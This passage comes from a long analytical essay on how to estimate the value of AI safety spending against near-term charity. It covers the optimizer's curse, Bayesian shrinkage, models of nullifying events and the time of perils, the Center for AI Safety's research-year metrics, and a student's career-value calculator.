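| 5,940 | 15.4 | 0.15 | 15.2 |

When a funder looks further ahead, the intervention she ranks highest will have a higher estimated impact but a lower actual one. She will be tempted to conclude that the best opportunities are in the long run.

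Shrinkage with the right prior eliminates the error. In year 540 the weight is one tenth, and a tenth of 4.9 is 0.49, which is the winner's true average. This works because the posterior mean is right on average for every signal, including the very high ones that win comparisons. The funder can therefore pick the highest posterior mean without correcting further for the selection.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage doesn't change their order. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the decision suffers too. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated an evaluator ranking thirty charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half of the charities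 were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative ones.

The correct weights in that simulation are 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With these weights, the evaluator chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any other strategy. At a = 1/60, effects 15 and 240 years away also get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a funder who compares near-term and long-term projects at face value is in much the same position as an evaluator who doesn't apply the weights.

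The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project that all use the same estimate of the chance of technical success. If that estimate is wrong, all the strategies look better or worse together. This makes the curse weaker in rankings of AI safety projects, since most of the estimates are multiplied by the same probability of catastrophe. It doesn't help when comparing AI safety with malaria, because that probability affects only the AI safety estimate.

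A funder also needs to know whether someone has already corrected the estimate. GiveWell's discount on deworming already allows for the possibility that a trial's result was partly luck. Such luck is one cause of the curse, so titotal thinks applying a separate correction would be a mistake. But titotal doubts that GiveWell, which relies on close scrutiny of its top charities, fully accounts for its own selection among them.

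### Where the right prior would come from

All of this depends on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the distributions come from. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. This approach is called hierarchical Bayes, and Gelman and two colleagues tested it in 2007. An analyst who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the variance of the signals to estimate the prior variance. If thirty near-term signals have a variance of 1.25 and the noise variance is 0.25, the prior variance is about 1.

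Estimating the prior variance from the spread of the signals stops working at long horizons. In year 5,940 the signals would have a variance of about 100, 99 of which would be noise. With thirty signals, an analyst can estimate a variance of 100 only to within about 26 either way, which is too imprecise to detect a prior variance of 1. The data therefore provide the least information about the prior at the horizons where it affects the result most.

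Ben-Haim's alternative avoids probabilities. The funder sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option whose estimate can be wrong by the most, relative to its typical error, and still meet that minimum. An option's robustness is its estimate minus the minimum, divided by its typical error. Suppose the grant has an estimate of 100 units and a typical error of 25, and the audit law has an estimate of 200 and a typical error of 150. If the funder needs at least 50 units, the grant has a robustness of 2 and the law 1, so she picks the grant. If she needs 90, the grant has a robustness of 0.4 and the law 0.73, so she picks the law. She no longer needs a prior, but her choice depends on the minimum, which may be just as hard to justify.

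### Priors and errors that are not bell-shaped

Extremely large values are practically impossible under a bell curve but only rare under a heavy-tailed distribution. A surprising signal should raise or lower an estimate depending on whether the prior or the noise has the heavier tail.

In the baseline case, the prior and the noise are both normal, with variances of 1 and 9, so the estimate gets a weight of one tenth. With the heavy-tailed prior, one intervention in a hundred belongs to a class whose effects have a standard deviation of 100. With the heavy-tailed noise, the baseline prior is unchanged, but one estimate in a hundred contains an additional error with a standard deviation of 100. The table shows the posterior mean in each case.

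| Signal | Both bell-shaped | Heavy-tailed prior | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 0.002 |

The assumptions hardly matter when the signal is 5. A signal of 20, however, is almost impossible for an ordinary intervention with an ordinary error. An analyst who uses a heavy-tailed prior concludes that the intervention is exceptional and accepts the signal, while one who assumes heavy-tailed noise concludes that somebody blundered and ignores it. If exceptional interventions and blunders are equally common and equally large, the two explanations are about equally likely and the posterior mean is around 10.

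Karnofsky and Ord disagreed about this. There is a case for a heavy-tailed prior in AI safety, because a few interventions might affect whether humanity survives while most affect very little. The case for heavy-tailed noise seems at least as strong, because an estimate of such an effect typically multiplies several guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. As titotal notes, the optimizer's curse is worse when errors are heavy-tailed and milder when true effects are.

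Rethink Priorities adds that the result depends on whether the prior has a heavy positive tail, a heavy negative tail or both, and that people who expect AI to go either really well or really badly may have a prior with two peaks. Suppose an analyst believes the value of the future is either +10 or −10, with equal probability, and receives a signal with a noise variance of 100. A bell-shaped prior with the same mean and variance would give the signal a weight of one half.

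| Signal | Posterior mean, bell-shaped prior | Posterior mean, two-peaked prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 9.95 |

The two-peaked prior makes her respond more to weak signals, because evidence for one peak is evidence against the other. She responds less to strong signals, since nothing can persuade her that the future is worth more than 10. When the noise is much larger, as at long horizons, the typical signal barely distinguishes the peaks, and the two priors give nearly the same answer.

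A funder needs a prior for the difference an intervention makes, which is separate from her beliefs about how the future will go. She may be certain that AI will lead to either paradise or extinction, yet think an audit law has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding which. Her prior for the law's effect then has a tall peak at zero, where the law changes nothing, and a tiny peak far out on each side, where it tips the outcome for better or worse. This heavy-tailed prior can justify taking a very large estimate seriously, provided that errors of that size are even rarer than real effects of that size.

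## Effects that last until something undoes them

The audit law can prevent extinction only while it is in force, but the benefit would outlast the law. Suppose it prevents an extinction in its tenth year and the legislature repeals it in its twentieth. Humanity is still alive after the repeal, and everyone born in the next thousand years owes their existence to the law. By contrast, the benefit of the bed nets in Webb's example ends when the people they helped have died.

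Extinction is a persistent state, meaning one that tends to continue once the world enters it. Webb concedes that a model of steadily growing noise describes such states poorly, because predictability can improve further into the future. Nobody can say today whether humanity will be extinct in 2200, but anyone who knew that it was could predict with near certainty that it would still be extinct in 2300.

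The difference between the two worlds is still a stream of value, so an analyst can write it year by year:

expected effect in year t = p × v(t) × S(t)

Here p is the change in the probability of entering the better state (negative if the intervention backfires), v(t) is how much better that state is in year t, and S(t) is the chance that nothing has undone the difference by then. It makes more sense to shrink the estimate of p once, toward a prior for p, than to treat each year's figure as a signal and shrink it as before. If she overestimates p tenfold, every year's figure is ten times too high, and that error doesn't grow with the horizon. After shrinking p, she can ask how v and S change over time.

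### Nullifying events

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model around S(t). Longtermism is roughly the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, and Tarsney asks whether it holds up when those effects are so hard to predict. In the model, a donor can spend $1 million either on public health or on lowering the risk of extinction, for instance through research on pandemics. The public health grant would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, or 10,000 years of healthy life. For the extinction grant, Tarsney counts only the benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now.

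Those benefits last until a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the donor made the grant. A later extinction is a negative nullifying event, because it ends the civilisation that the grant helped to save. A positive one puts a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, as when another intelligent species evolves on an empty Earth. If nullifying events of both kinds together occur at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened by year t is

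S(t) = e^(−rt)

It is easy to forget positive nullifying events, which bring about the same benefit later without the original intervention. If the audit law's main effect is to establish a habit of outside auditing, another legislature passing the same law five years later would nullify most of that effect. Tarsney expects r, the rate of nullifying events, to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, because people can fairly easily undo such reforms or achieve them later.

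Some historical evidence suggests that the effects of even large shocks can fade. David Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* (2021) cites studies of the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam that found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas half a century later. Some effects seem to have lasted for centuries, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but such findings are few and often disputed.

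Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction can be an exception. His example is the Space Guard Survey, an American programme that spent $70 million and mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. Assuming a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction, and 10¹³ future lives, Thorstad estimates a cost of $7 per expected future life. These inputs give about $42,000, and the $7 figure seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. At $42,000, the survey costs more than ten times as much per life as the best health charities. With a hundred times as many future lives, it would cost much less per life than they do, so the comparison depends on how long and how large the future will be.

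### The thresholds

To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, two trillionths of the total, so p is two trillionths of a percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney intends this estimate to be far too pessimistic.

In the first of two scenarios, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, roughly as it does now, for up to 500 million years. Multiplying those 6 billion years by p gives 0.00012 expected years of healthy life for each year the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 from the health grant, the difference must last about 83 million years on average, so r must be below about 0.000000012 a year.

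In the other scenario, humanity starts to settle other stars in the year 3022, with 300 million people around each star. Settlers move outward in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Adding up t³ × e^(−rt) over all future years gives 6 ÷ r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r multiplies the value by 10,000, at least until settlers have filled the Milky Way. The grant against extinction is worth more than the health grant if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. The table shows its value as a multiple of the health grant's.

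| Nullifying events per year (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 1 in 100 but sees no reason to rule out values close to zero. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses this figure in a reply to Thorstad. At that rate, the health grant is worth about 3,000 times as much as the other, even with the stars included.

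The threshold also depends on the pace of settlement. In Tarsney's model, settlers never pause. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds that if they spend a thousand years on each planet before moving on, the threshold falls from about 1.3% a century to about 0.15%.

A less pessimistic p changes the result just as much. Tarsney mentions an estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of 10⁻⁷ for $1 million, 5 million times the figure in the model. With that p, the grant against extinction is the better choice even if humanity never leaves Earth, as long as r is below 6% a year. So a donor can prefer that grant without believing in space settlement, provided she has good evidence about p.

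### Averaging over an unknown rate

Nobody knows r, and using a single best guess for it can be badly misleading. Suppose an analyst thinks r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and that humanity will settle the stars. At the average rate, about 1 in 2,000, the grant against extinction is worth 0.005 times as much as the health grant. If the analyst instead calculates the grant's value at each rate and averages the two results, it is worth about 16,600 times as much as the health grant.

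Tarsney uses this to set a minimum, assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less if settlement happens, and unfavourable values for everything else. The grant is then worth at least 47 times the health grant (a millionth of 47 million). The minimum rises to about 160 billion times the health grant when Tarsney also includes a 1 in 100 chance of settlement at 80% of the speed of light and a one in a million chance that stars will power computers running vast numbers of happy simulated minds.

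These minimum probabilities are Tarsney's own judgement, and Tarsney is uncomfortable with how the result relies on them. The grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference, and most of its value comes from cases that are themselves very unlikely. A donor who ignores extremely small probabilities could reasonably choose the health grant. Tarsney suggests that, on more hopeful assumptions about p and the future, the donor might have to ignore chances as large as 1 in 100 million to prefer the health grant.

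Uncertainty about r has a similar effect even without growth or space travel. Suppose each year of survival has the same value and that humanity, once safe from the present danger, faces a constant risk of extinction. If that risk is 1% a century, lasting safety is worth about 10,000 years of survival on average. If it is 20%, lasting safety is worth about 450. If an analyst thinks the two risks are equally likely, the expected value is about 5,200 years, and 96% of that comes from the low-risk case. Averaging the risks first would give 10.5% a century and only about 900 years.

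Survival is evidence that the risk is low. If humanity survives ten centuries, her confidence in the lower risk should rise from 50% to 89%, and her estimate of the risk in the following century should fall from 10.5% to about 3%. She therefore discounts more distant centuries at a lower rate, even though the risk is constant in both cases.

An analyst could also spread her belief over every possible rate. Say it follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that rates near zero are the most likely and higher ones steadily less so. To find S(t), she averages e^(−rt) over that distribution:

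S(t) = ∫ (1 ÷ m) × e^(−r ÷ m) × e^(−rt) dr = (1 ÷ m) ÷ (1 ÷ m + t) = 1 ÷ (1 + mt)

This is the same hyperbola that linearly growing noise produces, with m in place of a. But here the weight falls because something may have ended the effect, so the estimate moves toward zero whatever the prior mean. The decline slows because few things can probably undo an effect that has already lasted ten thousand years. Tarsney notes that a wide range of beliefs about the rate at which effects end leads to roughly this curve at long horizons, provided they don't rule out rates close to zero.

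Those low rates greatly increase the expected length of the future. If the analyst knew that r was exactly 0.1% a year, she would expect the future to last 1,000 years. If she instead has an exponential distribution over r with a mean of 0.1%, the expected length is infinite, or about 13,100 years if nothing can last beyond 500 million years.

She might want to apply both hyperbolas, one for noise and one for nullifying events, but she would then have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. An effect that has disappeared by the time researchers measure it appears as a forecast error in data like Bernard's, so his measured noise may already include some nullifying events.

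### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

People who work on extinction risk often believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that these beliefs are in tension. He starts from a model by Ord in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r (now per century).

Counting the present century, the future of a humanity that survives to the end of it is worth v ÷ r. An intervention that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and leaves later centuries alone, raises the chance of getting there by f × r. Its value is therefore

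(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on r, because a higher r means there is more risk to remove but less of a future to save. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth ten years of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth a century of value. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking 0.1 percentage points off a 20% risk is worth six months of value, while taking the same amount off a 0.2% risk is worth fifty years.

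The estimated value is still modest under more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, counting the present one as the first, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value stays constant but the intervention also cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, it is worth five ninths of the present century's value.

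### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis could reconcile high risk with enormous value. On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. The risk is high now, but if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will become very low and stay that way.

Let the dangerous period last N centuries, including this one, and let V be the value of the future after it. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth about

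f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

plus a small amount, less than f × v, for value during the dangerous period itself. The intervention pays off only if humanity also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20% risk, in centuries of present value.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
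|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the later risk has to be very low and the dangerous period has to be short. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever happens today, so might do better to enjoy the time left.

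A higher estimate of the risk per century, r, makes prevention more valuable only until r reaches 1 ÷ N, where the term r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) in the formula is largest. That limit is 50% a century if the danger lasts two centuries and 10% if it lasts ten.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become more destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. If the world's nations learned to act as one, a country with 5% of the world's population would consider the safety of twenty times as many people as before, and India or China less than seven times as many. The table suggests that prevention has enormous value only if the risk falls by a much larger factor.

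Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument from economic growth more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Under certain conditions, this spending drives the risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also direct them toward it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

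One reply is that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to matter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk, now 20% a century, will fall to 0.1% a century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries of value, 17 times as much as if she were sure the risk would never fall. Almost all of this value comes from the less likely case, as it did when she averaged over r. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply requires some reason to choose 10% over, say, 0.1%, at which nearly all of the increase disappears.

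### Whether safe AI would end the danger

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. This is probably the most important version of the hypothesis for AI safety, because the same work would help humanity both survive the present danger and end it.

Rethink Priorities examines this version in *Charting the precipice* and quotes Carl Shulman, one of its proponents. Shulman thinks the rate of extinction will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because AI that does what people want would block many threats, including those from AI that doesn't. He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%.

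Much of the danger from AI may come from a single transition, when humanity builds the first very capable systems. If so, humanity would face that danger only once, and nobody would need to explain how people could keep the risk low for centuries. But the invention of nuclear weapons was also a single transition, and they have remained dangerous ever since.

Rethink Priorities breaks the case for giving this work overwhelming priority into four claims:

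- The risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
- Safe advanced AI would bring the total risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The resulting future would be very long, very large and good.
- Morality makes bringing about such a future overwhelmingly important.

It divides these claims into 18 premises, all of them controversial to some degree. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 are true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be 2%. Rethink Priorities doesn't assign probabilities to the individual premises, and it accepts that some may be unnecessary. But it thinks a low credence in the whole case is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on this case alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%.

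The second claim could be wrong for several reasons. AI might make the world richer without making it much safer, or be unable to solve problems that are mainly political. It might also speed up other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which advanced AI accelerates growth but does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption raises the risk by a constant amount each year. Even if the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by only one in a million each year, humanity lasts about 1,250 years on average.

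Suppose AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction this century by one percentage point. If humanity survives, safe AI reduces the risk to 0.1% in every later century with probability q, and otherwise the risk stays at 10%. Counting from the present century, the future is worth 1,000 centuries in the first case and 10 in the second. The work is therefore worth about 5 centuries of value if q is 50%, 0.6 if q is 5%, and 0.2 if q is 1%. Rethink Priorities' figure of less than 1% is too low to use for q because it covers the whole chain of premises, including that AI is an existential threat.

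## From AI safety spending to a lower risk of catastrophe

A percentage point off this century's risk of extinction may be worth a fifth of a century or five centuries, depending on how long safety lasts. A funder also needs to know how much of that percentage point a grant will buy. Analysts usually work this out by multiplying along a chain:

value = dollars × output per dollar × fall in risk per unit of output × value at stake

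Suppose the grant that trains forty researchers costs $1.2 million and leads to 100 extra years of safety research. If each of those years lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million, the grant lowers that risk by one in 100,000. With 8 billion lives at stake, the grant saves 80,000 in expectation.

Funders have data on the first two links but only judgments about the third, from research to risk. They know what they spend, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists spending for the whole field. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, spent $400 million in 2025 and is expected to spend $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest, spent $60 million in 2025 and is expected to spend $350 million in 2026. A foundation can also count how many of its trainees go on to do research.

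The fourth link depends on how many people will live, how much future people count, and how an analyst turns lives into dollars. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values a life at roughly $10 million, as US policymakers do. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, if the spending works. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objected that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less. Both figures can be right, because $10 million is what Americans will pay to protect themselves and $5,000 is what a donor has to pay to save somebody else. A donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets needs the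 $5,000 figure.

### Counting quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that does research and runs training programmes, published models of the first two links. They measure output in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, at peak productivity, today, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with doctored inputs). Other work counts for more or less than this:

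research years per participant = role × ability × ∫ (time spent × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The role of professor has a weight of 10, and the roles of engineer and PhD student each have a weight of 0.1. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

The Center's simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The expected gain per student is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme yields 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per million dollars.

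That example leaves out the time discount. In the full models, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because a young field has few researchers and each one has more influence on its direction. The 58 years of work are then equivalent to 2.9, and the result drops from 58 per million dollars to about 3.

The Center compared seven real programmes with two baselines, which are simply paying a talented scientist for one year or a talented PhD student for five to study trojans (hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI system). The real programmes were:

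- Atlas, a ten-day programme with scholarships for high-school students
- MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates
- a student group at a top university
- stipends for undergraduate research
- a prize for detecting trojans
- a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference

| Programme | Research years per $1 million | Research years gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
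| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Scientist for one year (baseline) | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| PhD student for five years (baseline) | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |

The social comes out so far ahead mainly because it cost about $15 per participant. Nobody could spend a million dollars this way, since it would take nearly 200 such events, and the Center says socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. The Center also modelled two hypothetical programmes: a workshop with $75,000 less prize money, which would yield 7,000 research years per million dollars, and a prize for work on power-seeking AI, which it considers ten times as relevant as trojans, which would yield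 9,900.

### The multipliers behind the ranking

Readers asked how one scientist could produce 84 research years in one year. The modellers assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which the time discount and a small productivity adjustment reduce to 84. The calculation for the PhD student starts with the same 100 and multiplies it by five years, by 0.1 for the role, and by roughly one half each for productivity and the time discount. This gives about 12, while the exact calculation gives 8.7.

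The scientist's tenfold ability is an assumption about whom a funder could find and hire. In the models, participants in the student programmes have an average ability of between 0.9 and 1.5, and participants in the professional programmes have an average of exactly 1. One reader found every ability setting equal to 1 in the published code and asked where the 10 came from. A scientist of average ability would yield 17 research years per million dollars instead of 170, and MLSS, which looks nine times worse in the table, would then be slightly better.

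Another reader calculated that the social must raise the average relevance of its attendees' research by about 25%, or half a research year each, and found this surprising for a single event. The reader also noticed that the code divided the total gain by 400 attendees, although its other settings implied about 312.

The Center got its relevance figures by asking people who ran such programmes what participants worked on before and after. It acknowledges that this method is not robust, and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. It also estimates that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. The ranking within one group of programmes is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the time discount and related adjustments reduce the estimates for all three professional programmes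 by about the same factor of 14.

These models estimate effects on research but not the resulting change in risk. The Center chose not to estimate that change because doing so would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety. It suggested that others could choose a rate for converting research years into changes in risk. The unit also excludes the work of politicians and lobbyists, so the audit law would score zero however well it worked.

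Policy work has no agreed unit of measurement. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked people to trade off AI grants, one of which would improve US AI policy by five percentage points. One respondent complained that nobody could tell what 5% meant, and that about thirty good explanatory videos might achieve it because the government's competence on the subject was close to zero.

### A student's model of one career

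Forum users have built several calculators that extend to the last two links. Users of *How much does work in AI safety help the world* first estimate the total risk from advanced AI and then the size of the research community. Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, presents a more detailed calculator in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*. Hazem built it with help from the AI model Claude to compare a career in AI safety research with starting a company and donating the profits, and describes most of the inputs as deliberately cautious.

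| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Wrongly attributed to a forecasting group |
| Relative fall in risk per doubling of research | 5% | A forum comment |
| Research years added | 1.7, in a field total of 15,000 | Career length and productivity data |
| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | Hazem's judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Population data and assumed later risks |
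| Cost of saving a life by other means | $4,000 | GiveWell |

The 90 billion consists of the 8 billion people alive today and half of all expected future births. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion expected births. Hazem then halves this number because a catastrophe might not be permanent.

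Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is a tiny fraction of a doubling:

doublings = log₂(1 + 1.7 ÷ 15,000) = 0.000164

fall in risk = 0.000164 × 5% × 0.75% × 30% = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸

lives saved = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ × 90 billion = about 1,650

If saving a life costs $4,000, the career is worth as much as a $6.6 million donation to GiveWell's charities. Hazem's published figure is $13.6 million, about twice as much.

Hazem makes one further adjustment, but it can't explain the gap. The calculator counts a GiveWell donation at 74% of its face value, because saving a child today achieves less if advanced AI is about to end poverty or end the world. This raises the $13.6 million to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years in the career.

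A more likely explanation is that the calculator gives the researcher an equal share of everything the field achieves. Suppose all 15,000 research years together cut the risk by 15%, which is about what three doublings at 5% would do. A share of 1.7 ÷ 15,000 then comes to $13.8 million, close to the published number. This would also explain why the result falls so much under a "very skeptical" setting of 3%. Hazem reports a drop from $5.1 million a year to $1 million, although going from 5% to 3% per doubling should lower the result by only two fifths. If 3% is the effect of the whole field, an equal share is worth almost exactly $1 million a year.

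The 0.75% was also a mistake. In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem added a correction, warned that other numbers were probably wrong, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. With a risk of 25% and everything else unchanged, the career would save about 55,000 lives.

The 30% is also hard to defend. Hazem supports it by noting that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold each year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. That could mean that capable people are scarce, but it could equally mean that a growing number of applicants are ready to take any job the student turns down, which would push the share below 30%.

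### What another doubling of research buys

The lives saved are proportional to the assumed fall in risk per doubling.

| Fall in risk per doubling | Lives saved | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 | $0.13 million |
| 1% | 330 | $1.3 million |
| 3% | 990 | $4.0 million |
| 5% | 1,650 | $6.6 million |
| 10% | 3,300 | $13 million |

Nobody has measured this quantity, and the 5% is based on little evidence. It comes from a comment on an earlier model, Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022), which divided the whole field's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. The commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, when somebody choosing a career needs the marginal one. A thousand researchers are probably less than twice as likely to succeed as five hundred. The commenter proposed a constant percentage reduction in risk for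 each doubling of total effort, and said the results would be similar but a bit smaller if a doubling cut the risk by 5% to 10%. Hazem took the lower of these hypothetical figures as a default.

The idea behind the rule is that researchers do the most promising work first. If each doubling cuts the risk by 5%, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, leave 60% of the original risk. The value of one more research year is inversely proportional to the total already done, so a year of work was worth ten times as much when the field had accumulated 1,500 years as it is at 15,000. The same applies to money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Counting only that money, a further million dollars would buy about a third as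 much risk reduction at the end of 2026 as at the start.

The simplest alternative, which people still use, is to divide the field's total benefit equally among its researchers. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) does this for two cases. Its pessimistic case gives the whole field a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and divides the benefit among 10,000 researchers, which works out to one life saved per year of work. Its central case assumes a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points and 2,500 researchers, which works out to one life saved per five minutes of work. Such an average is useful for judging whether the field as a whole has been worthwhile, but if returns diminish, it will usually overstate what someone deciding whether to join would add.

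Returns may also increase over some range. Another commenter on Taylor's model imagined a brilliant researcher who could never make AI safe alone but might do it with a whole organisation. If a problem needs a hundred people working together, the first ninety achieve little until the last ten join. The commenter doubted that anyone could write down a realistic returns curve.

A third possibility is that research must reach some unknown level of quality before it prevents a catastrophe. If belief about whether it will get there follows a logistic (roughly bell-shaped) distribution, each improvement in quality cuts the odds of catastrophe by a constant percentage, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At low risks, this barely differs from cutting the risk itself. If the risk is 0.75%, cutting it by 5% lowers it by 0.038 percentage points, and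 cutting the odds by 5% lowers it by 0.037. But if someone puts the risk at 99%, cutting the risk by 5% lowers it by almost 5 points, while cutting the odds by 5% lowers it by 0.05. The most pessimistic people should therefore expect the most from safety research if it cuts the risk by a constant percentage, but if it cuts the odds, people who think the outcome is about even should expect the most.

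### How short timelines change the estimate

All these models need a date after which more research stops mattering, usually the arrival of AI that can do most human work. Hazem's student graduates in 2029 and has until about the end of 2032, which is roughly 3.6 years. Hazem then discounts the student's output for inexperience, using data on Norwegian academics, among whom the less productive half produce 15% of the work. A graduate counts for 0.3 research years in each of the first two years and 0.7 in each of the next two. The total is 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7 research years.

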